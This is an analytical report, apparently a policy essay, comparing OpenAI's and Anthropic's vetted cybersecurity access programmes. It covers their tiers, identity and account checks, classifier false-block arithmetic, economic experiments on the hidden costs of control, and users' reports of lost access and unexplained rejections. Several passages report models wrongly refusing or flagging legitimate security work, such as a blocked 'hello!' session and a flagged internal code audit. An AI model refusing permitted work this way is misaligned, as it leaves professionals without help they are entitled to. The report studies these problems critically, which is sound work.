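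The tiers have split up what used to be a single permission. In an approval email that the company Fintable received on 2 September 2026, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic promised that Claude would no longer block "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default. Under the October rules, basic pentesting and red teaming belong in Red Team Access. Anthropic says that members who joined before the change keep their access to older models on the old terms and move to a suitable tier for the new ones. A member placed in Defense Access would have a stronger model but permission for fewer tasks.

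Applying for Defense Access is fairly simple. Individuals prove their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and an owner or administrator applies on everyone's behalf. The organisation must attest that its staff log in with multi-factor authentication (a second proof besides the password) and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it must use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It does not require a certificate or other formal proof of competence at this level.

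Red Team Access demands much more evidence, and the amount depends on who applies:

- An in-house team shows that its employer has a security programme, for example through a current ISO 27001 certificate (an audited standard for information security) or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It names its leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It then adds professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.
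- A testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue.
- A smaller firm without such a proof must supply four things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.
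- A government team gives much the same evidence as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. This makes sense for a reviewer who has never met the applicant, since anyone can write a profile. The preference also favours testers whose work leaves a public record, which confidential client work often doesn't. A redacted report partly solves that problem by letting a firm show its work without naming the client.

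The organisation must also attest to stronger controls. Staff need company accounts and devices that the organisation controls, and it must restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. An attestation is a promise, but Anthropic enforces some of the requirements itself. For instance, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive for the upper tiers until an administrator turns off API keys.

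Anthropic aims to review Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but it warns that reviews are taking longer because of high demand. In the October version of its help page, it promised all applicants an answer within seven business days. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, which helps with defensive work but not with a penetration test that must start before the review is finished.

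For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government and sets no target. Applicants must show that they have authority to test the type of system involved and list what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides the decision with the government. An applicant that trusts Anthropic may therefore still hesitate to describe the weak points of a national power grid in an application that another country's officials may read.

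Red Team Access allows up to 75 users in an organisation and Specialized Access up to 25. Every administrator in the developer console counts towards the limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose access until the number falls back within the limit. The organisation can add only people from the team it named in its application. These limits keep the number of accounts worth stealing small, but adding one user too many can interrupt everyone's work. Defense Access has no default limit.

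Access turns on automatically for individuals and small-team plans, while administrators of larger accounts assign it to chosen roles or workspaces. Individuals therefore have fewer settings to get wrong than with Daybreak.

### A tester who works for clients

The rules are most burdensome for the kind of work this tester began with, attacking someone else's system. By default, Anthropic's tiers cover only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. A firm that works for clients must first get a tier and then get separate approval for each service it sells. Anthropic aims to decide on a service in about a week, and both steps would take a new applicant about three weeks if Anthropic met its targets. Clients can't apply in the firm's place, because Anthropic tells them to have the testing firm apply.

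Individuals can't get Red Team Access, so a tester who works alone would have to apply as a business. The route for small firms requires two certified testers, but she might still qualify if her business held a recent CVE credit in its own name.

OpenAI's rules are less clear about contracted penetration tests. Daybreak users may test systems that others own if they have explicit permission, which a contracted tester has. But the onboarding guide restricts Daybreak to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services", which include contracted tests. OpenAI refers customers with externally facing work to a separate partner programme. A tester who used Daybreak for a client without asking first could break the terms while believing that her contract protected her.

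### What the checks prove

The table compares the two programmes.

| | Daybreak | Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Blue: adults and organisations. Red: organisations | Defense: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized: organisations |
| Identity | Identity check for individuals; business check for organisations | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie; organisations add registration details |
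| Competence | OpenAI may ask organisations about their security capabilities | Defense: description of the work. Red Team: accreditations, certificates, published work or test reports |
| Authorisation | User agrees to test only systems that she owns, operates or has permission to test | In-house and government red teams: confirmation that someone approves each test in advance. Specialized: evidence of authority over that type of system |
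| Account security | Individuals: physical key. Red: single sign-on. GPT-6 Cyber through the API: registered network addresses | Defense: multi-factor login and short-lived keys. Higher tiers: controlled devices, network controls and background checks |
| What it unlocks | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised ones | The same models in each tier, with permission for riskier work in the higher ones |
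| Target decision time | None in the onboarding guide | Defense: two days. Red Team: two weeks, currently longer. Specialized: none |
| What stays forbidden | Malicious or unauthorised work; resale; use in customer-facing products | Mass destruction, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and stated malicious intent; client work without separate approval |

Both programmes test identity and account security fairly well, but only Anthropic's upper tiers have a detailed public standard for competence. Authorisation is the weakest part of both, because neither programme asks for the contract behind a particular request. Anthropic asks an in-house team to confirm that it has a procedure for approving tests, which doesn't show that anyone approved a particular test. A small firm may submit a contract as evidence that it is genuine, but the contract can be almost a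 year old and concern another client.

This is hard to avoid when a review takes two weeks or more, because a firm has to apply before it knows which systems it will be testing. The developer can judge whether the firm usually works with permission, but it can't check whether it has permission for the next job. When the tester later asks the model to reproduce the payment flaw, the developer knows that a professional is asking but still doesn't know whether the owner of the payment system agreed.

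Knowing that much is still valuable, as the earlier arithmetic on wrong blocks shows. Suppose vetting removes nine in ten malicious requests, so that 10 in every 100,000 requests are malicious, and the developer keeps a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests. The classifier would make about 210 wrong blocks for each correct one, compared with 21 before vetting. Blocking would be worthwhile only if answering a malicious request did more than 210 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. The real ratio could be higher, because security professionals send more of the requests that a classifier tends to flag.

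However, the malicious requests that remain are probably more dangerous than average, because they come from people who managed to pass the checks or steal an account from someone who had, and a more permissive model answers them. This is a good argument for the physical keys and controlled devices, even though the developer can't use them to judge whether a tester is honest or skilled.

The two companies also differ in what they forbid after approval. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy forbids dual-use work that is malicious, unauthorised or beyond what the owner allowed. Anthropic bans some acts in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding. This ban would stop work that an owner might reasonably pay for, such as testing whether her system could survive an attack, but it has the advantage that nobody needs to verify her consent. Approved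 users of both programmes can still be refused help with work that the rules allow.

Procedural fairness depends partly on how well applicants can predict the decision. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who could have access for legitimate work. Its current overview lists identity, risk and intended use as criteria, along with the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last criterion is hard to call objective. Someone who protects three small shops does much less for the ecosystem than someone who protects an operating system, but is just as legitimate a user.

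Anthropic's list of requirements for Red Team Access is easier to use, because a firm can check its documents against the list and see what is missing. Anthropic says that an applicant who matches the description may still fail. Anthropic also weighs factors that documents can't change, such as an organisation's legal environment and whether its main customers are military.

### Biology

Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't relax the safeguards on biology. Anthropic's tiers adjust only the cybersecurity safeguards, and those for biology stay on even in the Specialized Access tier. OpenAI likewise keeps its other safeguards in place for Daybreak users. It has a separate special access programme for the life sciences, for which it examines the institution, including its biosafety controls.

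A physical key protects the account, whereas biosafety controls protect the place where somebody might turn the model's answer into living material. Requiring these controls also means that a scientist can't qualify on her own record alone, however good it is. A researcher who studies both malware in laboratory equipment and the organisms that the equipment handles would need two approvals, and the one for malware research would count for little in her application for the biological work.

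### How many people have access

OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's account of the November launch. It may have met part of its April goal of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but the figure is imprecise and doesn't separate Blue from Red. The main help pages for Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program don't give the number of members or the share of applications that succeed. Anthropic's warning about high demand suggests a queue for Red Team Access, but this could be due to many applicants or few reviewers.

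OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names some members: the European Union's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. It also reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in a month. This shows heavy use by one large customer, but not how an ordinary applicant fares.

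Both companies also use subsidies to attract defenders who might not otherwise take part. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help the maintainers of open-source software. Subsidies should increase enrolment, but they make enrolment a poorer measure of trust because some people will join for the money.

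Others may join for the publicity. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, a security vendor uses its acceptance to promote its product. Approval is useful to such a company even if it dislikes the checks.

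## How being controlled changes people's willingness to cooperate

Before entering a vetted access programme, a tester may have to show her passport, buy a security key and agree to let the developer keep her prompts. The developer can insist on those steps because it controls the access she wants. It has much less power over whether she describes her work candidly, stays within scope when nobody is likely to notice, or reports a fault she has already found a way around. In experiments on a closely related question, economists have tested whether imposing a requirement makes people give less beyond what is required. They call this loss a hidden cost of control.

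### What people infer from a limit

One explanation is about expectations. Suppose a person can share some money with a partner and dislikes disappointing him. If she starts with *w*, gives *x* and thinks he expects *E*, her satisfaction might be

*w* − *x* − *g* · max(0, *E* − *x*),

where *g* is the guilt she feels for each unit by which she falls short. If *g* is greater than 1, guilt costs her more than the money is worth to her, so she gives exactly *E*. If *g* is less than 1, she gives nothing.

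Now the partner imposes a minimum, *m*. A selfish person's gift rises from zero to *m*. A conscientious person may conclude that he expects little more than *m*. She is still as conscientious as before, but her gift then falls from *E* towards *m* because she thinks he expects less. Whether the partner gains overall depends on how many people of each kind he deals with and how much the minimum changes their beliefs.

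People may also resent the distrust that a limit implies, or dislike losing a choice. The economist Dirk Sliwka suggested in 2007 that some people infer from a limit that most others are selfish, since those in charge feel the need for control, and that people who follow the crowd then behave selfishly too. These possible causes have different remedies. A good explanation of the rule can correct a mistaken belief about what the developer expects, but it doesn't restore the freedom that the rule took away.

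### Falk and Kosfeld's experiment

The best-known test is Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), which paired people as a principal and an agent. The agent had 120 points, worth real money, and could transfer any number of them to the principal, who received two points for each one transferred. A selfish agent would transfer nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Agents said in advance what they would transfer in each case.

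| Minimum available | Average transfer with control | Average transfer without control | Principal's average income with control | Principal's average income without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 24.4 | 50.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 35.0 | 46.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 50.8 | 53.4 |

The weakest control reduced cooperation the most. Principals who imposed a minimum of 5 could expect about half as much as those who imposed no minimum, while a minimum of 20 made little difference. Most principals seem to have foreseen this, since about three-quarters of those who could impose a minimum of 5 chose not to, compared with about half of those who could impose 20.

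A weak limit does badly because it gains little from the least generous people and still offends the most generous. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten agents would freely give 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 40, 50 and 60 points, an average of 25. A minimum of 5 gains 15 points from the three who would have given nothing. The other seven would have given 250 between them, so they would cancel the gain by cutting their gifts by 6%. A minimum of 20 gains 70 points from the four lowest givers. The five who would have given more than 20 would have to cut their gifts by almost a third to cancel that gain.

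Agents under control still gave more than they had to, averaging 12.2 when the minimum was 5. Some people do only what the controller enforces, while others hardly react to being controlled.

Falk and Kosfeld also looked for the cause. Agents correctly believed that principals who imposed a limit expected to receive less than those who didn't. When asked about their feelings, most of the agents who had reacted badly said they took the limit as a sign of distrust and a restriction of their autonomy. In another version, the experimenters set the minimum at 10 themselves, and agents gave more than they did when a principal had chosen the same minimum. Since the limit was identical, this is good evidence that agents were reacting to the principal's decision.

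### What happened when others repeated it

*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants from different subject pools. The results largely confirmed that hidden costs exist. But the costs were usually too small to undermine the effect of control significantly, so the principals' large losses in the original experiment don't look typical. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

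The researchers also gave participants the original study's questionnaires, which asked how motivated they would feel at work in various imaginary situations. These answers did resemble the original ones, and people described a stronger aversion to control than they had just shown with money at stake. To investigate, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with another 228 people and paid everyone a flat fee, whatever they chose. In that version, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits.

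This matters for judging what AI users say about gates. A professional who writes on a forum that identity checks have destroyed her goodwill loses nothing by saying so, and may still complete the checks when a contract depends on them. However, users also lose little by giving or withholding some of the cooperation that developers want. Reporting a false refusal, for example, takes a few minutes and is unpaid. People probably have more generosity to withdraw when it costs them no money, so the flat-fee version may be a better guide to fault reports than the paid one. Surveys could therefore overstate the effect of gates on applications while being roughly right about their effect on smaller favours.

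### When control does little harm

Schnedler and Vadovic's *Legitimacy of Control* (2011) examined whether people react less badly to control they consider legitimate. Its model uses the kind of guilt described above, which leads an agent to try to meet the principal's expectations. The paper proposed that a limit seems more legitimate if it isn't aimed at one particular agent, or if it protects what the principal already owns. Its experiments supported the idea that people react less badly to control in these cases.

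This may be because people learn little about what the principal expects of them individually from a limit that applies to everyone, so *E* in the formula hardly changes. Similarly, most customers know that every shop has a lock on its door, and they don't treat it as a comment on their honesty. A customer learns much more about what the shopkeeper thinks of her if he follows her around the aisles.

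Distance also seems to reduce the harm that control does. The economist Bruno Frey argued that monitoring damages goodwill mainly within a personal relationship, because strangers have less goodwill to lose. If he is right, stricter monitoring of remote workers should backfire less. Barkema's *Do top managers work harder when they are monitored?* (1995), a study of managers in Dutch firms, fits this prediction. Monitoring by a parent company was associated with longer hours, while monitoring by the manager's own chief executive was associated with shorter ones. Experimenters later ran a version of the minimum-transfer game both in a laboratory and over the internet, and control worked better online. People online also responded less warmly when the principal chose not to control them, so distance reduced the benefit of trusting people as well as the harm from controlling them.

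Control therefore does the least harm to cooperation when the limit is strong enough to achieve something, applies to everyone in the same position, protects something worth protecting and comes from someone the person hardly knows. Giving people a say in the limit may also help, since they are likely to resent it more otherwise.

### Australian nursing homes

Laboratory games last about an hour and involve small sums. Evidence from Australian nursing homes covers a longer period and comes from people whose jobs depended on the result. In the late 1980s, government teams inspected 410 homes in four states against 31 standards of care, and researchers interviewed the homes' directors. Braithwaite and Makkai used these data in *Trust and Compliance* (1994) to test whether homes that inspectors trusted would get worse, because managers exploit trust, or improve, because trust creates goodwill.

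Homes tended to improve after inspections in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. That supports the second prediction, but the inspectors didn't choose at random which homes to trust. They were more distrustful of homes that seemed at risk of slipping into poor care, and intervened more in them. If they were good judges, some of those homes would have declined however the inspectors treated them. The study therefore shows a positive association between trust and later compliance, but the inspectors' ability to predict which homes would decline could explain part of it.

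The outcome is also only partly voluntary. The law required the homes to meet the standards, but inspectors came rarely, and the rest of the time the quality of care depended largely on the staff. An approved AI user who has promised to stay within scope is in a fairly similar position. *Why openness with health inspectors pays* (1994), which used the same 410 homes, examined the quality of the information that homes gave inspectors, which is more clearly voluntary. Good homes were typically open with inspectors, while poor homes were typically secretive. Openness kept homes from looking as though they had something to hide, and it gave inspectors information they could use to help the homes improve.

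Staff benefited from being open with inspectors because the inspectors could walk through the building and check what they had been told. A language model can't check a tester's claim that she has her client's permission, and in the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, requests that mentioned an authorisation or a defensive role were refused more often. If candour brings users no benefit, a developer can't expect them to be as open as the staff were with inspectors, even if it asks politely.

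Regulators can trust people and still be strict with them. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) compared nursing home inspection teams by their attitude to failures. Some teams disapproved firmly but treated the managers as people worth keeping on good terms with, which criminologists call reintegrative shaming. Others stigmatised the managers, and others were tolerant and understanding. Compliance rose after visits by the firm but respectful teams and fell by about the same amount after visits by the stigmatising ones. Results for the tolerant teams were in between. This suggests that a developer may be able to keep a strict rule and preserve goodwill if it doesn't treat people who run into the rule as suspects.

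The respectful approach worked better where the nursing home and the inspection team depended on each other, and it had no effect where they had no link. This makes the result hard to apply to AI companies, because most users never deal with anyone who works for one. Unlike an individual who uploads her passport to complete a checklist, a large customer with a named contact at OpenAI is somewhat like a nursing home with regular inspectors.

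In *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), Makkai and Braithwaite found partial support for the idea that managers of small organisations comply better when they think inspectors are likely to catch violations. So the nursing-home research as a whole doesn't suggest that regulators should stop checking. Braithwaite and Makkai recommend that regulators begin with dialogue and trust, and become more punitive if someone abuses that trust.

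Starting with trust is hard for the most dangerous AI capabilities. An inspector who trusts a bad home can return, find the problem and make the home correct it. A developer that helps the wrong person with a pathogen may have no chance to correct the mistake, so it has good reason to check people first. Starting with trust is more practical for low-risk defensive work, where a mistake does limited damage and the developer can withdraw access.

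### American pathogen laboratories

In biology, the closest precedent for vetted access is the US regime for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts that a 1996 law required the health department to list these agents, control transfers of them and set training requirements. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress strengthened the oversight of laboratories and restricted access to the listed agents, so that scientists had to pass a government background check before working with them.

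Many feared that the US select agent rules would drive researchers away. *Pathogen Security* reports that the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman argued the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable to the diseases. Dias and colleagues (2010) looked for such effects in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They examined the published literature on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover, as a control.

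Research grew, and the number of papers a year, the number of authors and the arrival of new authors all pointed to a stimulus after 2002. More organisations worked together, and contrary to what the researchers expected, the work didn't become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. But they found two negative effects. Author turnover rose, which didn't happen in the *Klebsiella* literature, and research became roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by papers per million dollars of US funding.

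The increase in cost doesn't measure cooperation, because a scientist can respect a rule, follow it willingly and still spend half her week on the paperwork. The researchers also can't attribute all of the increase to the rules. Funding for biodefence rose very quickly after 2001, and output per dollar would have fallen anyway if laboratories received money faster than they could hire people or if they spent it on new buildings.

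Author turnover is a closer measure of cooperation, since leaving a field is one way to refuse its conditions. But the same increase in funding could have attracted scientists who published one paper on anthrax and then returned to their old subject. Bibliometric data can't separate these scientists from those who left because of the background checks.

The growth in research is equally hard to interpret. Vetting didn't prevent the field from expanding when the government paid generously for the work, which should reassure supporters of vetted access. But that growth isn't evidence that the scientists trusted the government or thought the checks were fair. OpenAI's subsidies for defenders make enrolment hard to read as a sign of trust for the same reason.

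### Security researchers and legal threats

Security researchers often find flaws in other people's products. They can report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it, which is called coordinated disclosure. They can also publish it, sell it or say nothing. Reporting it to the vendor is cooperation, because the researcher usually has no duty to do so.

A working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed 414 researchers for *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016). Of these, 92% generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, but 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor. Researchers who had chosen another route, such as going public, had mostly done so because a vendor disappointed them, usually by communicating badly. Only 15% expected payment, while 70% expected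 regular communication about the flaw.

If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least 52% generally cooperated with vendors and also said that a legal threat might stop them. So the threat doesn't seem to have turned most of them against disclosure itself. They more likely decide vendor by vendor. Researchers volunteered for the survey, and those who dislike dealing with vendors may well have ignored it, in which case the 92% cooperation figure is too high for the profession as a whole. The 60% figure for legal threats reflects what people said they might do, and the experiments with hypothetical choices are a reason not to treat it as a forecast.

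A refusal from a chatbot is much milder than a letter from a lawyer. In access gating, the nearest equivalent to such a letter is the risk that asking for help will count against the user. When a tester reports an unexpected block, OpenAI asks for the exact message its system classified as suspicious, and she may wonder whether the company will hold it against her account. Developers could easily remove that worry by promising that a good-faith report won't trigger an investigation. The survey also suggests that many researchers would care more about hearing what happened to their report than about getting a reward.

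### From the experiments to AI users

The game's minimum of 5 points could hurt a generous agent's feelings but never prevented her from giving 25, whereas a safety classifier can stop a tester from doing a job she has already promised to a client. Her anger at a false refusal is partly about being distrusted and partly about the lost time, and a more tactful message helps only with the distrust. The hidden-cost experiments measure only the effect of distrust, so they are a poor guide to the total effect of a gate that makes many mistakes.

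The benefits also differ in scale. Control in the game could gain a principal between 10 and 40 points from each selfish agent, depending on the minimum, but in the original experiment other agents gave enough less to cancel that gain. A gate that prevents one serious attack on a hospital could be worth having even if a great many testers resent it. Evidence that control makes people less cooperative is therefore useful for deciding how to design gates, and is only rarely an argument against having them.

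AI users are in an exchange with the company, which could make them react to control less or more strongly than the agents in the game did. Those agents owed the principal nothing and got nothing back, so every point they gave was a gift. An AI user gets access in return for her passport and her agreement to data retention, and she will probably treat these as conditions of the service. She may complain about them, but she has no gift to withdraw. On the other hand, she already pays a subscription, and may see fault reports as unpaid work for a company that has just refused to do what she pays for. Control is therefore more likely to reduce fault reports and candour than the number of applications.

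Participants in the game also couldn't leave and could withdraw only by giving the minimum, whereas an AI user can switch to another model. A survey limited to approved users would therefore miss the people who most dislike the checks and make the programme look more popular than it is. Competition may limit the damage, though, because it gives developers a commercial reason to stop offending their users.

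The research on distance suggests that users will take a company's precautions less personally than those of a colleague or a long-standing client. But the same distance makes friendly treatment less effective. A developer that writes a warmer refusal message shouldn't expect the improvement respectful inspectors achieved, and would probably gain more by reducing wrong refusals.

AI users often know why a restriction exists, whereas agents in the game had to guess. Many security professionals deal with attackers every week and understand why a company would hesitate to hand out working exploits. The researcher at AppSec Santa lost time to a block but accepted that it had been right. The reason has to fit the restriction, however. Keeping exploits from criminals doesn't explain a block on a session that contains only "hello!", and a user who meets enough blocks like that may begin to doubt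 the stated reason for the others.

Some gates are also more legitimate than others in Schnedler and Vadovic's sense. A blanket limit applies to everyone, so the tester can infer almost nothing from it about what the developer thinks of her, even though it may obstruct her more than any other gate. An identity check that every applicant must pass is similar. A flag on her own account is personal, and most people who receive one may be innocent, as the arithmetic on wrong blocks showed. Cutting off an account after a few flagged requests is therefore likely to damage goodwill more than blocking the requests would.

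The weakest limit produced a poor result in the original experiment, which is a reason to be wary of symbolic checks. Asking applicants to tick a box saying they are not criminals would stop very few criminals and would insult some honest people. A physical security key is more of a nuisance, but it blocks a real method of attack and also protects the user's own account. If AI users react to control as Falk and Kosfeld's agents did, the developer should drop the checkbox and keep the key. This is only a reasonable guess, because later repetitions of the experiment found smaller effects.

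### No one seems to have asked the users directly

No survey or experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how vetting for AI access affects security researchers' or biologists' willingness to cooperate. The closest studies instead examine the wording of refusals (Zheng and colleagues) and how often models refuse (Campbell and colleagues). Security professionals have expressed real frustration in interviews, but only a handful were interviewed, and journalists chose them. There is even less evidence from biologists, apart from individual complaints such as the one from the Institute for Disease Modeling about Fable 5.

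A survey would be a start, especially if it included people who had considered applying and decided against it. But what participants said about control differed from what they did with money at stake, so it would be worth observing behaviour as well. A developer could randomly assign applicants to see the same checklist with or without a specific reason for each check. It could then compare how many people in each group finished, how fully they described their work and, over the following months, how many faults they reported. Both groups would face the same checks, so the experiment wouldn't weaken security.

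OpenAI can presumably see where individuals give up when they apply for Daybreak Blue, because they go through its checklist in a fixed order. If most of them stop when they have to buy a physical key, the obstacle is probably cost or inconvenience. If they buy the key and stop at the identity check, they may be unwilling to give the company or its contractor their documents. If OpenAI published the share of applicants who abandon each step, outsiders would learn more about users' trust than they do from the total number of members.

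## Refusals of access, lost access and appeals

Some applicants complete every step of a vetted access programme and are still refused, and others are admitted but later lose access. By then they have handed over a passport or bought a security key, so they have already cooperated more than people who never applied. How the developer treats them may determine whether they keep describing their work honestly and reporting faults.

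### What fair treatment can achieve

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied a similar problem in policing and the courts, where officials disappoint people every day. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again about a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts in between, the fairness of the procedure did more than the outcome to explain how legitimate they thought the authorities were. Tyler's later work divides procedural fairness into four elements, which apply to a refused tester as follows:

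- Voice: she can give her side before the developer decides, or at least before it closes the case.
- Neutrality: the developer applies the same rules to everyone and can show that it did.
- Respect: it treats her as a customer with a problem and doesn't assume that she is a suspect.
- Trustworthy motives: she believes that it is trying to reach the right answer, and isn't just protecting itself or saving money.

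Tyler claims that fair treatment keeps people cooperative even after a decision goes against them. A refused applicant usually can't tell whether the decision was right, because she doesn't know what the developer knew or how it weighed the risks. But she can see how the developer treated her, so she judges the decision by that. If the process convinces her that the developer has a right to decide, she may follow its rules even though she dislikes the result.

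Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues (2013) tested part of this in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*. Police in Queensland, Australia, ran 60 roadside breath-testing operations, and the researchers randomly chose half of the operations to use a new script. Officers using the script explained that they stopped cars at random, said why drink-driving worried them, invited questions and thanked the driver. Drivers in both groups received a questionnaire to post back. Drivers who heard the script rated the encounter as fairer and reported better attitudes to the police in general.

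Only about 13% of the questionnaires were returned, and they recorded opinions, not behaviour. Sober drivers also get the result they want from a breath test, so the trial provides little evidence about how people respond to an unfavourable decision. The result did not hold in a Scottish version of the trial, reported in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015), where drivers in the scripted group were less satisfied with their treatment.

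Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed the wider evidence in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate and to obey the law, but argued that nobody had shown that fair treatment causes the obedience. People who already respect the police may interpret the same encounter more kindly, and people who are polite and law-abiding may get better treatment to begin with. Most studies compare one set of opinions with another, so they can't rule out either explanation.

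The same difficulty affects what AI users say about vetting. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, several people call Anthropic's programme smooth and OpenAI's broken. Most of those who praise Anthropic say or imply that it approved them, and those who criticise OpenAI had been refused, so they may prefer Anthropic's procedure or just its decision.

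Developers would have a reason to offer explanations and appeals even if Tyler were wrong about cooperation. An appeal can correct a mistake, and a legitimate tester who regains access benefits even if she thinks no better of the company.

### The loss of Daybreak Blue access in August 2026

Nine days after OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue on 10 August 2026, users were complaining on the company's forum that they had lost access. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several wrote that the application page had reset as if they had never applied, and that they had received no email or warning. One had been a member for eight days and another for one day. A third had been approved more than a month earlier, when the programme was still called Trusted Access for Cyber. These are users' own reports, and some posts appear in more than one thread, so counting posts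 would overstate how many people complained.

OpenAI then confirmed in a notice in the thread that there had been a technical issue. It said that "a limited set of users" would have to verify again and should look for an email with instructions. OpenAI also explained on its help page that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It said members whose access hadn't changed didn't need to do anything. OpenAI didn't say how many people had lost access.

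OpenAI apologized on the help page: "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." It promised to review new applications from the affected users under its current requirements, but did not guarantee approval.

The two statements leave it unclear what the error was. According to the forum notice, a fault had cut off people's access. According to the help page, OpenAI fixed a fault and then removed people, which makes most sense if the fault had given some of them access without a proper check. In that case, those approvals were the mistake, and some of the later refusals may have been correct. The difference matters to a user who lost access because it determines whether she ever had a valid approval.

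Some users then followed the instructions but did not regain access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), the user who had been a member for more than a month wrote that support confirmed the technical issue had caused the loss and told them to reapply. The new application produced a message that the user's identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result, which it called "definitive". Another user reported three failed attempts, after which the page no longer started the process. A third exchanged more than 20 messages with an automated support system before learning that it could neither change nor report the user's status.

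The posters reasonably suspected that the August fault was still causing these failures, but similar complaints predated it. One user in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* had lost access on 7 July after a paid plan lapsed. OpenAI's email said the user could take out an eligible plan and reapply. The user did so, submitting the same documents that OpenAI had accepted before, and got the same ambiguous message. So either the verification system had a problem before August, or it was rejecting these people for undisclosed reasons. Nobody in the threads about the August loss reported getting access back, but people whose access returned had less reason to post.

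OpenAI did fairly well on motives, one of Tyler's elements, because admitting the error and apologising within days gave some evidence that its motives were good. It did badly on voice, since users could reply to the email but support couldn't change the result. Outsiders couldn't judge its neutrality because it gave no reasons. One poster asked OpenAI to review the affected cases as a group instead of treating each new refusal as unrelated to the original fault. That would have been a sensible remedy. Restoring everyone's access during the review would have been riskier, since the fault may have let in people nobody had checked.

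Two users who posted also became warier of doing what OpenAI wants its users to do, though two cases can't establish a general effect. The long-standing member hesitated to verify again in case a second attempt caused another problem. In the thread about the verification bug, a customer paying £90 a month, whom OpenAI had refused without explanation, wrote that they now worried that asking ChatGPT anything related to security could lead to a ban. ChatGPT had been flagging this customer's attempts to audit an internal codebase.

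### What refused applicants can do

Both companies have changed their rules on refusals since the summer. The table sets out the versions in force at different times.

| | Another attempt | Appeal | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not supported | Not supported | Support can't give details |
| OpenAI, late November 2026 | If the verification process offers one | Support can't override the decision | Support can't give details of the checks |
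| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not described | Report or appeal form | Two common problems to check first |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | After seven days | No appeal form in the programme guide | Common mistakes and advice on stronger evidence |

OpenAI's August rule was strict, but the verification page contradicted it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher who had passed the identity check run by OpenAI's contractor, Persona, reported that the page kept inviting another attempt. A member of OpenAI's support staff replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. The researcher tried four or five times anyway, and pointed out that telling a rejected applicant to retry made no sense. The researcher also said that a colleague on the same team had got through after a few tries on different devices.

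By late November, OpenAI had revised its rules to match its product more closely. Applicants may submit again if the process offers another attempt, but support still can't grant access or explain the result. Retrying helps someone who submitted a bad photo, but does little for someone the system keeps rejecting for the same undisclosed reason.

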